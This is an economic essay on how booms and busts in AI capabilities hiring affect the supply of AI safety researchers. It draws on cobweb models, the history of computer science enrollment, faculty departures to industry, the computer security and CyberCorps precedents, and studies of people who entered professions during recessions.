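The results are more extreme if the boom is brief. Suppose demand returns to 100 − graduates after one period, just as the 64,400 students the boom attracted finish their degrees. Market pay falls to 35.6, and 1,809 people want to enter safety. The next class is only 38,480, pay recovers to 61.5, and 625 enter. A hype-driven boom would look more like this, but the 1,809 depends on safety employers keeping their pay at 50 and hiring everyone, and they might be unable to do either in a slump.

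### What decides the long-run result

The long-run loss of 33 entrants depends on how strongly people respond to pay. The table above uses an elasticity of 1, meaning that a 1% rise in market pay reduces the safety share by about 1%. For an elasticity of e, the share is 2% × (50 ÷ market pay)^e.

| Elasticity (e) | First period | Second period | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 857 | 1,244 | 1,059 |
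| 1 | 735 | 1,201 | 967 |
| 2 | 541 | 1,121 | 806 |

In the long run the boom raises the number of graduates by 16% and market pay by 20%. The two effects cancel when 1.16 × (50 ÷ 60)^e = 1, which gives a break-even elasticity of about 0.81. The boom eventually increases the number of safety researchers if graduates respond to pay less strongly than that, and reduces the number if they respond more strongly.

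The break-even figure is an elasticity of supply, since it compares the growth in graduates with the growth in pay that attracted them. A boom therefore helps safety in the long run if pay affects students' choice of subject more than it affects graduates' choice between safety and other work. Freeman's long-run estimates of 3 to 4 would raise the break-even point well above 0.81 and improve the long-run outlook for safety.

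That conclusion is tentative. Freeman's estimates describe people who chose a profession several decades ago, and the number of graduates with the research skills safety employers want may grow more slowly than the number of degrees. Current pay gaps between capabilities and safety jobs show what employers offer but not how many people would switch, so they do not reveal the other elasticity.

Higher safety pay would also change the outcome. In the first period, with an elasticity of 1, safety employers would have to raise pay from 50 to the market level of 68 to keep 1,000 entrants. In the long run, 51.7 would be enough because there are more graduates to recruit from. If they matched the long-run market pay of 60, they would get 1,160 entrants, at a total cost 39% higher than before the boom. Employers with a fixed budget could not afford this. At a pay of 60, their budget would support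 833 new researchers, down from 1,000 before the boom and fewer than if they had kept pay at 50.

A limit on places reduces entry more in good periods than in bad ones. With at most 1,000 places, the number of entrants in successive periods would be 735, 1,000, 812 and 1,000. The safety field would still face both shortages in full but would gain nothing from the surpluses, so its total over 16 years would fall to about 3,550. With only 700 places, 700 people would enter in every period.

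These figures don't account for candidates who reapply after being turned away. Some of the 201 turned away in the second period might still be available in the third, when 188 places are empty. Fellowships could keep them in the field until then, as postdoctoral posts did in physics, but most are too short to cover the four years.

### Whether students look ahead

In a cobweb model, students are myopic, meaning that they assume today's pay will still be on offer when they graduate. Many economists found this implausible, since a student who sees a crowded lecture hall can guess that the job market will be crowded too. The alternative is to assume rational expectations, which means that students use all the available information and are not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. R. Peter Pashigian applied this assumption to lawyers in 1977 and, according to Syverson, found that their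 market adjusted too slowly for the cobweb model to describe it.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, used a similar approach for engineers. An earlier version of the work featured in a workshop that led to the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000). In outline, its four equations are:

1. **pay = demand conditions − b × all working engineers**
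2. **new entrants = a function of expected career value, prospects in other professions and last year's entrants**
3. **working engineers = last year's engineers − those who left + new entrants to the profession**
4. **expected career value = the sum of expected future pay, with later years counting for less**

In the first equation, pay depends on the size of the whole profession, whereas in Freeman's model it depends on the size of the latest graduating class. This change alone makes the market more stable. If a normal class adds 4% to the profession, a class twice that size adds 8%. In the fourth equation, students consider earnings over a whole career instead of a starting salary.

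Ryoo and Rosen estimated the model with data from the Current Population Survey (a US government household survey), the Engineering Manpower Commission and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They expressed most quantities as ratios, such as engineering graduates to all college graduates and R&D spending to GDP, so that general growth would not dominate the results. They then tried assuming that students base their expectations on future pay, past pay, a mixture of both, or current pay alone. The last assumption produces the cobweb.

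They concluded that students do look ahead and that enrollment is "remarkably sensitive to career prospects." Because students look ahead, supply is less volatile than in a cobweb model, though it still responds strongly to demand. In their model, high enrollment discourages others from entering even before those already enrolled graduate and affect pay.

This is good evidence against complete myopia, but it does not show that students forecast well. Ryoo and Rosen say only that a model with "some forward-looking elements" fits the data "reasonably well." Freeman's model also fits, and the two are hard to tell apart using enrollment figures because both predict fewer new students after a large class, either because pay has dropped or because students anticipated the drop.

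The difference matters for safety. Students in the worked example might correctly foresee pay at graduation, or they might expect the average of that figure and current pay.

| What students expect | First period | Second | Third | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pay | 735 | 1,201 | 812 | 967 |
| The average of current and future pay | 735 | 1,045 | 945 | 967 |
| Future pay | 735 | 967 | 967 | 967 |

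The first loss happens even with foresight, because nobody can enlarge a class that is about to graduate. But foresight removes the surplus of graduates that would have made up for much of that loss. Over four periods, about 3,640 people enter safety if students have perfect foresight, compared with 3,860 if they are myopic, so students' mistakes help the safety field in this example.

*Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, a Canadian study based on Ryoo and Rosen's theory, gives some idea of how long the market takes to adjust. After a permanent increase in R&D spending as a share of GDP, the market took about two to eight years, plus four years for training, to come within 80% of its final state. A one-time increase first raised the number of science graduates, which then fell below its usual level and stayed there for a long time. Forward-looking students can therefore still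 produce a slump after a boom, though a milder one than in the cobweb model.

Ryoo and Rosen also concluded that subsidies to train engineers ahead of demand were misplaced unless officials knew more about the future market than students and employers did. This is a reason to doubt that governments should pay for extra computer science degrees in general. It applies less clearly to safety research, because most people who benefit from safer AI do not pay for it, so salaries may be too low to attract as many researchers as society needs.

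The model also fits doctorates less well than bachelor's degrees. Participants at the National Research Council workshop noted that a student starting a doctorate has to guess at pay seven or more years ahead. Research grants create demand for graduate students to staff projects, whether or not anyone will want to hire them afterward. Some students may also overestimate their chances of making a discovery or winning tenure, and so keep entering a field where the typical person is poorly paid. Students who hope to do important safety research could make the same mistake, especially if they hear only about the successful researchers.

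### Immigration as a shortcut

The cobweb model depends on a long delay between a rise in pay and the arrival of new workers. Employers can shorten that delay by hiring people already trained elsewhere. An appendix on the model in the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) argues that skilled immigration has had this effect since the United States expanded temporary work visas in 1990. An employer can bring in an engineer within about a year, while a new graduate takes four years to train. Cycles should therefore be faster, with smaller changes in pay.

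Evidence from computing supports this. *Pathways to Adjustment* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2013) compares the booms of the 1970s and 1990s. Employment changed more in the later boom and pay changed less, and immigration is central to the paper's explanation. The supply of graduates abroad had also grown. India awarded 176,000 first degrees in science and engineering in 1990 and 455,000 in 2000.

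Bound's 2015 study with Braga and others added foreign hires and people switching from other occupations to the Freeman and Ryoo–Rosen models. The authors chose the model's parameters to reproduce the market of the 1990s and early 2000s, then simulated what would have happened if companies had been unable to employ more foreign computer scientists than in 1994. In 2004:

- pay for computer scientists would have been 2.8% to 3.8% higher
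- 7.0% to 13.6% more Americans would have worked as computer scientists
- total employment of computer scientists would have been 3.8% to 9.0% lower
- enrollment in computer science would have been 19.9% to 25.5% higher

The ranges reflect uncertainty about demand. If computer scientists create enough new work for one another, or if companies would otherwise have moved jobs abroad, immigration would reduce pay and domestic enrollment less.

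In the worked example, if 8,000 qualified people arrive from abroad in the first period of the boom, market pay rises to 60 instead of 68, the next domestic class is 58,000, and the cycle never starts. If the new arrivals are as likely as other graduates to choose safety, safety gets 967 entrants in that period. If none of them choose it, safety still gets 833, compared with 735 without immigration, because immigration limits what competing employers have to pay.

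Visa rules limit how well this works. Congress originally capped the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled temporary workers, at 65,000 a year, and by the mid-1990s employers tended to use them all. The visa also ties workers to the employer that sponsored them, so someone a frontier lab sponsored for capabilities work can move to a safety nonprofit only if the nonprofit sponsors a visa too.

People who switch occupations mid-career also avoid the four-year delay because they do not need another degree. The delay therefore applies less to senior safety posts than to junior ones.

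### Why workforce forecasts failed

In 2000, at the request of the NSF and the Sloan Foundation, the National Research Council reviewed attempts to predict shortages and surpluses of doctoral scientists and engineers. It concluded that nobody had produced accurate forecasts, although people had been trying since the 1950s and economists had a theory of pay, a theory of enrollment and decades of data. Almost all the models had at least one serious fault, such as a wrong assumption about how the market worked or poor data. Unexpected events could also make a sound model's forecast wrong.

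*Predicting doctorate production in the U.S.A* (1990) compared nine major forecasts of how many doctorates American universities would award in the 1970s. One was quite accurate, but as a group they were consistently too high, partly because the forecasters had mostly assumed that students would keep pursuing doctorates at close to the existing rate even though demand for graduates was falling. They had left out students' response to the job market, which Freeman was measuring at the time.

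Later forecasters made the opposite mistake and predicted a shortage of scientists. According to a critical commentary from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, there was much talk in the 1980s of a coming seller's market for scientists. It never arrived, and unemployment among new PhDs in technical fields rose.

The council was particularly wary of "gap" models, which subtract the expected number of scientists from the expected number of jobs and assume that nobody responds to the difference. A shortage raises pay, attracts students and leads employers to reorganize the work or hire people with other training. When those adjustments are slow, employers may accept weaker candidates, so a shortage can show up as lower quality even when every post is filled. Estimates of a talent gap in AI safety have the same weakness if they hold pay, hiring standards and the safety share constant.

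The council also advised the NSF to stop producing or sponsoring official forecasts, partly because a predicted shortage of scientists could help the agency's case for funding. John Armstrong, a retired vice president of IBM, told the workshop that predictions of falling demand got much less publicity than predictions of shortage. If that is still true, students hear more about the start of a boom than about its likely end.

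Turning points are the hardest to forecast, and they matter most to someone choosing a degree. Workshop participants noted that turning points showed up in the data only years after they had happened. A student in 1965 could not have used any model described here to predict that the physics job market would collapse before 1971, and no one can use these models to predict the year in which an AI boom will end.

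The council viewed conditional forecasts more favorably. These work out what would happen under given conditions, as the safety example does. Its most reliable result is the early loss, which occurs whether or not students look ahead, as long as safety pay lags behind the market, few extra workers can come from elsewhere, and safety employers initially had places for everyone. The later gain is less certain because it requires students to misjudge the market and employers to have room for them when they graduate.

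## Three computer science booms and the shortage of teachers, 1975 to 2022

In Freeman's model of engineering, and in Ryoo and Rosen's, every student who wants to enroll can. But American computer science departments turned students away in the 1980s. Roberts (2016), in *A History of Capacity Challenges in Computer Science*, argues that the field's first two busts look alike on a graph but had different causes: universities restricted admission in the mid-1980s because they were short of faculty, and students left after 2001 because the dot-com bubble had burst.

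The table shows the turning points, using rounded US Department of Education counts of bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences.

| Year | Bachelor's degrees | Point in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 42,000 | First peak |
| 1994 | 24,500 | First trough |
| 2004 | 59,500 | Second peak |
| 2009 | 38,000 | Second trough |
| 2022 | 108,000 | Third boom, still rising |

Degrees trail enrollment by two to three years because students seldom change subject in their third or fourth year. The degree peaks of 1986 and 2004 therefore reflect enrollment declines that began in about 1983 or 1984 and in 2001 or 2002.

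### How departments ran out of teachers in the 1980s

The first boom came with the personal computer and plenty of well-paid jobs. Roberts, who chaired a new computer science department at Wellesley College at the time, describes it in *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?* Undergraduate demand grew by 15% to 20% a year in the late 1970s, which compounds to 75% to 107% between 1975 and 1979. Over the same four years, PhD-level computer science faculty in the United States rose from 805 to 837.

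Universities could not hire enough professors to end the shortage. In 1979, American and Canadian universities awarded 248 doctorates in computer science. Fewer than 100 of those graduates chose academic careers, though more than 650 academic positions were open. Companies hired the rest, along with some existing professors. People in the field called this "eating our seed corn" because companies were hiring away the teachers who would have trained their future employees.

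Departments coped in ways that made the shortage worse. Kent Curtis of the NSF reported in 1982 that 80% of universities were increasing teaching loads and 66% were relying more on graduate students or part-time teachers. At 35%, faculty had fewer opportunities for research. Curtis pointed out that graduate students could see these conditions and would be less likely to want academic jobs.

Some universities retrained professors from other subjects to teach computing. In the summer of 1984, nearly 400 professors attended these programs, which lasted from two weeks to three years part-time. Roberts thinks academic computer science could not have survived without these recruits. But few of them could have supervised computer science research.

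From about 1984, most departments limited admission to the major. Berkeley accepted only students with a perfect 4.0 grade average. Wellesley, which had to make six offers in 1982–83 to fill one faculty post, set a minimum grade for its major in 1983. The limits reduced class sizes but turned students against the faculty. Roberts enjoyed teaching much less and left for a research laboratory.

By 1994 the number of degrees had fallen 42% from its peak. Roberts says the collapse had nothing to do with student interest. The circumstances of 1984 support this, since technology companies had come through the recession better than manufacturers and Apple had just released the Macintosh. But the claim is probably too strong for the later years. By Roberts's own account, students came to see computer science as competitive and unwelcoming, even at colleges that had never limited admission. Engineering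 enrollment was also falling. Admission limits are the best explanation for the sudden turn, but they may not explain the whole 42%.

The damage could last. Purdue's computer science department, the oldest in the country, ranked in the top ten through the 1970s but dropped significantly after the crises of the 1980s, according to Stanford University's *Resources for the CS Capacity Crisis*.

This case suggests that a shortage of teachers can limit the supply of safety researchers before a shortage of safety jobs does. A boom in student interest produces more candidates only if universities can teach the additional students. If companies hire away the teachers, the number of graduates can fall while interest is still high.

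### The dot-com crash and the slow return of students

Enrollment was flat from 1991 to 1996, which gave departments time to rebuild their faculties before the web brought students back. Degrees then grew by an average of 15% a year from 1997 to 2003, as Roberts recounts in *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?*

Universities soon had trouble hiring again. In 1997–98 they filled only about half of their open tenure-track posts in computer science. In 1999 the University of Washington recruited four professors and lost five, while Cornell hired three and lost six. One of the six, Thorsten von Eicken, left for a start-up even after learning that the department had voted to give him tenure. Roberts thinks universities would probably have had to restrict admission a second time if the industry had not collapsed first.

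The NASDAQ, a stock index with many technology companies, fell from 5,132 in March 2000 to 1,108 in October 2002. Students began choosing other subjects, but those who had enrolled during the boom were still finishing their degrees. The largest class of the cycle graduated in 2004, four years after the market peaked.

Companies were hiring at the pre-crash rate again by 2004, but student numbers did not rise substantially until after 2007. Roberts attributes the delay to memories of the crash and a widespread belief that software jobs would soon move to India and China. In 2006 the ACM, a professional society for computing, reported that the United States had more information technology jobs than at the height of the boom. Students do not seem to have believed such reports. When Maria Klawe, then dean of engineering at Princeton, gave a talk on the field's good prospects, the online comments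 were at least ten to one against her.

Mehran Sahami, who helps run computer science education at Stanford, saw the same pattern there. In *Computer Science Degrees and Technology's Boom-and-Bust Cycle* (Johnson, 2018), he describes comparing the number of students who declared the major each year with the NASDAQ. The two rose and fell together at first, but when the index recovered, enrollment kept falling amid news about offshoring.

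This delay does not fit either economic model well. Myopic students should have returned once jobs were plentiful again, and students who forecast accurately should have returned even earlier. Roberts's explanation rests partly on anecdotes, but bad news evidently discouraged students for several years after jobs came back. If an AI bust had the same effect, safety employers could have money to hire but a shrinking supply of new graduates.

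### The third boom and the professors who left

The number of degrees began to climb again after 2009. Johnson reports that it rose from about 39,000 in 2010 to more than 64,000 in 2016. Sahami said that faculty numbers had not kept pace at all. Universities hire slowly because a tenured professor may stay for life. A strong industry also attracts more students to the courses while hiring away people who might teach them.

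According to Stanford University, open faculty positions in computer science outnumbered candidates by about five to one, and most institutions had to restrict access to the major or to classes. National degree counts still kept rising, so limits in many departments do not always end a boom, although they can exclude students who would have done well.

Companies competed especially hard for AI professors. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarizes a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Over that period, earnings for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

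Moves from universities to companies became more common after 2017, mainly because young researchers were joining large, established firms. Researchers who moved permanently published 65% fewer papers a year. Students at their old universities lost a teacher, and researchers elsewhere had far fewer of their papers to learn from.

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, tried to measure how such departures affected students. They searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities and found 211 with tenured or tenure-track posts who had gone into industry between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded start-ups; 70 kept a university affiliation. Annual departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018.

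For each of 84 universities, Gofman and Jin divided the number of AI professors who left each year by the total number of AI professors. They averaged this departure rate over the years before each class graduated and compared it with the number of graduates who later founded AI start-ups. Their sample contained 504 such founders, who graduated between 2010 and 2018. The model is:

**ln(1 + AI founders) = university effect + year effect + β × departure rate + φ × department rank + error**

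The university effect removes lasting differences between universities, such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley, and the year effect removes trends they all shared. The coefficient β measures how the number of founders changed at universities that lost more professors than usual.

When the departure rate for tenured professors was one standard deviation (about 2 percentage points) higher, there were about 5% fewer founders. In a similar comparison, affected students' start-ups raised about 20% less early money, a drop of $1.66 million from the average. The effects were clearest when tenured professors left four to six years before the students graduated, which was before many of them had arrived. Master's and doctoral students were affected more than undergraduates, and losing a specialist in deep learning (neural networks with many layers) mattered most.

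Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations. Start-ups in other areas of information technology did not suffer, as they should have if a downturn in the university's city had driven out professors and discouraged start-ups. The affected universities also attracted no fewer doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships, so the best applicants do not seem to have gone elsewhere. Gofman and Jin conclude that students most likely founded fewer companies because they had learned less about AI.

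The size of the effect calls for caution. Gofman and Jin's LinkedIn search found, on average, only 71% of the AI professors at the four universities they checked. Founders were also rare, at about 0.67 per university per year. Because the model uses one plus the number of founders, a 5% fall at that average means roughly one fewer founder for every 12 graduating classes. Companies may also have hired more graduates from the affected universities, leaving fewer to start businesses. Gofman and Jin think this unlikely because the effect was strongest at top universities, whose graduates employers already knew about, but their data do not show what non-founders did.

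They did not count researchers of any kind, so their study is only indirect evidence about safety research. Still, alignment research requires advanced knowledge of AI at least as much as founding a company does, and some students who lost a professor were probably less prepared for either. Because of the four-to-six-year delay, the students of professors who left in 2018 were still graduating in 2024.

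### Where new AI doctorates go

A university can replace departing professors only if enough new doctoral graduates want academic jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the first jobs of people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada. The last column is the share who went into industry, among those who took jobs in industry, academia or government.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Industry share |
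|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 67% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

Until 2022, almost all the growth in new AI PhDs went to industry. Academia hired about as many new AI PhDs in 2022 as in 2010, even though computer science had many more undergraduates to teach. After 2022, the number going into industry stayed nearly flat, while the number going into academia almost doubled.

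Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. The figures do challenge it for new graduates, but they do not cover professors who leave in mid-career, whom Gofman and Jin studied. Academic jobs can also include temporary research posts, like those many physicists took around 1970.

The shift may already have reversed. The Computing Research Association, whose annual Taulbee Survey of computing departments supplies the AI Index figures, has 2025 data on computing doctorates in all specialties. In a fixed group of 63 departments, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. Across all responding departments, the jobs of more than a quarter of new US doctorates were unknown, so changes of a few points may not mean much.

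Universities were still losing teachers in 2025. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that 90% of responding departments lost at least one faculty member that year. In a fixed group of departments, tenure-track faculty numbers fell at every rank, with assistant professors down 6.6%. New enrollment was also falling by then, so classes did not necessarily get larger.

### Computer security as a precedent

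Computer security is probably the closest precedent for AI safety research. It was small when the dot-com boom began, and its specialists try to prevent harm while most people in computing are trying to build more useful products.

Eugene Spafford, who directed a security laboratory at Purdue, counted recent doctorates in computer security in *One View of A Critical National Need* (1997). Over the previous five years, American and Canadian universities had awarded about 5,500 doctorates in computer science and engineering. The four main US security centers had produced 16 of them, or about 0.3%, and only three of the 16 graduates had gone into academic careers. Other universities also trained some security researchers, so security's true share was higher, but Spafford found their output too irregular to rely on.

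New security PhDs were scarce because few universities could train them, not because pay was low. Research money came mostly from the military and went to a narrow set of problems, and no federal program supported the centers over the long term. Companies were offering new security PhDs from Purdue almost $100,000, compared with about $67,900 for an average assistant professor on a twelve-month appointment. The higher industry pay drew away the graduates who could have taught the next students.

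Spafford proposed scholarships, awards for young researchers who became professors, and lasting support for the centers, at a combined cost of $20 million to $25 million a year. Even 100 more trained people a year would have been a huge increase.

Computer science degrees grew quickly over the next few years, but security doctorates remained rare. In October 2001, Spafford told the House Science Committee in *Statement of Eugene H. Spafford* that 23 universities with some of the largest security programs had together awarded 20 security doctorates in three years. The boom had also made work harder for security professors, who often had to teach basic computer science because their departments were short of staff. Rising enrollment filled the buildings, and some researchers kept equipment and students in converted storage closets.

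Research money was also scarce. One federal grant program received 133 proposals that year and could fund nine. William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, told the same committee that no funding agency had ever considered itself responsible for basic research on computer and network security, according to Route Fifty's *More money is needed for cybersecurity, researchers say* (2001).

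### What the CyberCorps scholarships achieved

The CyberCorps Scholarship for Service program enrolled its first 31 students in the fall of 2001. It pays tuition and a stipend for up to three years, and recipients must then work in cybersecurity for an equal period, usually in government. The National Science Foundation's *2023 Biennial Report* (2024) put the number of graduates at 4,512 by October 2023, or about 200 a year. The National Security Agency was the largest employer, with 762 of them.

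GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), an audit for Congress, put the program's scholarships at about $621 million for more than 4,707 recipients, or roughly $130,000 each. GAO also found that nobody knew how long graduates stayed in their jobs, because only 32% to 50% of recipients answered the government's surveys.

Few CyberCorps graduates were trained as researchers. In 2022 and 2023, 52.1% earned master's degrees, 40.3% bachelor's degrees and 5.4% doctorates. Spafford warned in 2001 that the program would not address the shortage of PhDs. University staff who run it have since told CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, that they want room for more doctoral candidates.

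Congress tried to help research more directly with the Cyber Security Research and Development Act of 2002, which the House Science Committee (2003) reviewed a year later. Progress seems to have been slow. Georgia Tech's *Cybersecurity Bottleneck* (2009) reports that Sy Goodman, a professor there, was still warning Congress about the small number of security PhDs. In Government Technology's *Guarding Information*, an undated article from after the centers had grown, Spafford put the national total at fewer than 100 security PhDs a year, about 15 of them at Purdue. The total was still small, but Purdue alone was producing almost as many in a year as the four main centers had in the five years before 1997.

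On balance, this evidence suggests that targeted funding did more than the general boom to supply security specialists. The fastest growth in computer science degrees did little to increase the number of doctoral students in security and took up their teachers' time. The CyberCorps scholarship program began as general enrollment was starting to fall and still supplied thousands of people to government. The general field did contribute, since computer science was the most common major among scholarship holders.

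The number of specialists the money added is much less certain. Security graduates already had good offers from companies, and some CyberCorps students would surely have entered the field without a scholarship. No comparison with similar students who did not get one is available. The case for targeted money is also stronger for practitioners than for researchers, because scholarships pay students but do not add professors to supervise doctorates. A similar program for AI safety would be limited by the field's shortage of mentors unless it also paid for supervision.

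Tying training to government jobs also left students exposed to hiring cuts. From February 2025, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew job offers to CyberCorps students during federal cutbacks, according to Defense One (2025). If graduates can't find qualifying work within 18 months, their grants become loans, often of more than $100,000. Several graduates told CyberScoop that they regretted joining. MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown* reported that the government planned to give graduates more time and had not yet required anyone to repay. A scholarship for AI oversight roles could leave its students in the same position if it allowed only government jobs and a hiring freeze came as they graduated.

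## Who entered lower-paid work in downturns, 2000 to 2020

When the dot-com crash turned students away from computer science, people who already had degrees still had to find jobs. If a bust leads able people to take lower-paid work they value, a slump in capabilities hiring could help safety research even while enrollment falls. Economists have tested something close to this by comparing people who entered the same profession in good years and in bad ones. But none of the main studies measured what the entrants valued. Someone who takes a teaching job in a recession may always have wanted to teach, or may want a secure salary.

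### Florida teachers who started in recessions

The usual explanation comes from the economist A. D. Roy's 1951 model, in which people choose the occupation that pays them the most. Suppose schools pay every teacher $50,000, while businesses pay between $30,000 and $80,000 depending on ability, with equal numbers of people at every pay level. In a normal year, the people who apply to teach are those who would earn less than $50,000 in business, and their business pay would average $40,000. If a recession cuts business pay by 10%, people who would normally earn up to about $55,600 in business also apply, and the average normal business pay of applicants rises to about $42,800. The schools then get more able teachers even if they hire at random from the applicants.

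Nagler, Piopiunik and West (2019), in *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers*, tested this on almost 32,600 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in Florida's public schools. They used test scores from 2000–01 to 2008–09 to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' results:

**pupil's score = α × last year's score + pupil, class and school characteristics + grade and year effect + teacher's effect + error**

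After allowing for years of experience, teachers who started their careers in a recession were 0.11 standard deviations better at raising math scores than those who did not, and about half that for reading. The difference was largest among the best teachers, at almost 0.2. The comparison covered teachers who started in 40 different years, eight of which were recession years.

An average difference of 0.11 is small, but most of these people would have become teachers anyway:

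**average gain = share who entered because of the recession × difference between them and the people they replaced**

The share of new teachers who entered because of the recession is unknown, but if it was 10%, they were about 1.1 standard deviations better than the people they replaced, a very large difference. Nagler and colleagues estimated that the average gain across all new teachers was worth about $13,000 a year per classroom in pupils' future earnings, or more than 20% of a Florida teacher's salary.

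The state of the economy mattered mainly at the time people started teaching. Recessions up to three years earlier or later had no clear effect and, with one exception, neither did recessions at the ages when people typically choose or finish a degree. The effect was weakest among people who became teachers before 25. This suggests that a downturn can improve a profession's intake without changing what anyone studies, partly by attracting people who have already tried something else.

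The main doubt is whether better candidates applied in recessions or schools hired fewer people and chose more carefully. Nagler and colleagues favor the first explanation because the number of new teachers did not clearly fall in recessions and because schools are poor at identifying good teachers from their credentials. They acknowledge that they cannot settle the question. They also could not observe anyone who quit before 2001, which makes the results for older cohorts less reliable.

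The sample also includes only eight recession years, and teachers who started between 1980 and 1982 were no better than average. But when Nagler and colleagues excluded all teachers who started in a recession, higher unemployment was still associated with better teachers.

Schools usually keep hiring in recessions because the number of teachers they need depends on the number of pupils. Florida was short of teachers throughout the period, and from 2003 a state law required smaller classes. Nationally, local education employment typically rose in recessions, except in 1980–82 and after 2008. Teachers who started in 1980–82 were no better than usual, which might mean that a profession attracts better recruits in a recession only if it has jobs to offer. But the teachers who started in 2008–09 were exceptionally good, so the pattern is not consistent.

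### Economists who applied or graduated in downturns

Boehm and Watzinger (2014), in *Stable sectors may benefit from recessions by recruiting more talented workers*, found a similar pattern in academic research. They counted the publications of 13,624 people who earned economics doctorates at the 30 leading American universities between 1955 and 1994, giving more weight to influential journals. Economists choose between universities and better-paid private work at least twice, when they apply for a doctorate and when they finish it, so Boehm and Watzinger looked at the economy at both points.

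| | Applied in a downturn | Graduated in a downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academia | Lower | Higher |
| Publications in the first ten years | 17% more among those who stayed | 12% more per graduate |

The number of students starting doctorates did not vary with the economy. If more people apply in a recession for the same number of places, universities can admit better students. Some of these students leave academia for business once the economy recovers, but those who stay are unusually productive. Their lead in publications kept growing for 15 years, so a lasting difference in ability is a more likely explanation than a temporary burst of effort.

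The evidence on who stayed in academia is weaker than the evidence on publications. Boehm and Watzinger counted people as academics if they taught at an American economics, business or finance department or belonged to the American Economic Association, which also has members outside universities. When they counted only faculty, the link between graduating in a downturn and staying became small and statistically uncertain. They also guessed when people had applied by subtracting six years from their graduation date.

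Oyer (2006), in *The Macro-Foundations of Microeconomics*, studied much the same profession and found that a weak job market did lasting harm. Oyer collected the résumé booklets that seven leading economics departments had sent to employers, and traced the careers of 2,393 people who looked for jobs between 1979 and 2004. Oyer treated the number of academic openings advertised each year as a matter of luck, since nobody starting a doctorate can predict the market five or six years later.

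When the number of openings rose by a tenth of its 1980 level, a graduate's chance of a tenure-track job at a ranked university rose by about 3 percentage points. Starting in such a job raised the chance of holding one at least three years later by about 55 percentage points, although the uncertainty range runs from roughly 10 points to almost 100. In a typical year, only 1% to 2% of the people in these jobs had moved into them from elsewhere.

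A better first job also seemed to make people more productive. Oyer estimated that someone who would otherwise publish 10 to 15 papers in ten years would publish about one more if they started at a university ranked around 30th instead of around 50th. Lighter teaching, stronger colleagues or higher ambitions could explain this. The estimate is imprecise, and Oyer found no such relationship seven years after graduation.

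### How selection and scarring can both be true

Economists use "selection" to mean a downturn's effect on who enters a profession, and "scarring" to mean the lasting damage a poor start does to a career. To measure selection, we would compare people who enter in a recession with those who enter in a normal year. To measure scarring, we would compare a person's career after a bad start with the career the same person would have had after a good one.

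Suppose the average entrant in a normal year produces 100 units of research. Recession entrants are able enough to produce 120, but poor first jobs reduce their output by 10%, to 108. The field still gets 8% more research per entrant, even though each recession entrant is worse off for having graduated in a recession. The gain would disappear if poor first jobs reduced their output by about 17%.

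Boehm and Watzinger's 17% figure for people who applied in a downturn is probably the best estimate of selection, because most of them looked for jobs several years later, in a different economy. The 12% figure for people who graduated in a downturn combines selection with scarring. Boehm and Watzinger think poor first jobs hid some of the selection effect in that group.

Some of the disagreement with Oyer is over definitions, since a recession can make economists more likely to stay in research of some kind and less likely to get a good tenure-track post. But the two studies do conflict on whether people who applied in a downturn were more able. If they were, they should have found better first jobs. Oyer checked this using the state of the economy five years before people entered the job market, and found no sign of it. Oyer's sample was much smaller and from later years, so it may have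 missed a modest effect.

*The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, a review in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, concludes that people who start work in a recession suffer large initial losses that tend to fade after ten to fifteen years.

The early losses also depend on what people studied. Joseph Altonji and colleagues studied Americans who graduated from 1974 to 2011 and found that a large recession cut average earnings in the first year by about 10%, but significantly less for graduates in higher-paying subjects (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*). Computer science is one of those subjects, so an ordinary recession may push its graduates toward lower-paid work less than it pushes others. A slump centered on technology companies would affect them more.

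### People who joined a boom

If busts send able people into lower-paid professions, booms should draw them away. Oyer's *The Making of an Investment Banker* (2006) studied this using a survey of people who earned Stanford MBAs between 1960 and 1997. It found that more of them went to Wall Street when the stock market was strong, and that those who started there because of the market were much more likely to work there later. Nagler and colleagues report Oyer's estimate that starting in investment banking in a strong market added $1.5 million to $5 million to lifetime earnings. Stanford MBAs are an unusual group, but their careers show that a few good years in the stock market can affect where people work for decades.

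In a 2012 study, Pian Shu found a related effect among MIT graduates. As Nagler and colleagues summarize it, classes that graduated when unemployment was one percentage point lower produced about 5% fewer patents a year. This is probably because a strong economy led more graduates into jobs where people seldom invent things. Patents are an imperfect measure, and the study covers only one university.

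In the earlier worked example, a boom in capabilities work cut the number of people entering safety from 1,000 to 735 in its first period. The finance evidence suggests that many of those 265 people would not move to safety when capabilities pay fell, because by then they would have careers elsewhere. The later recovery would have to come mostly from new graduates. But the Florida results suggest that some of them would switch to safety, since the effect of recessions was strongest among older entrants.

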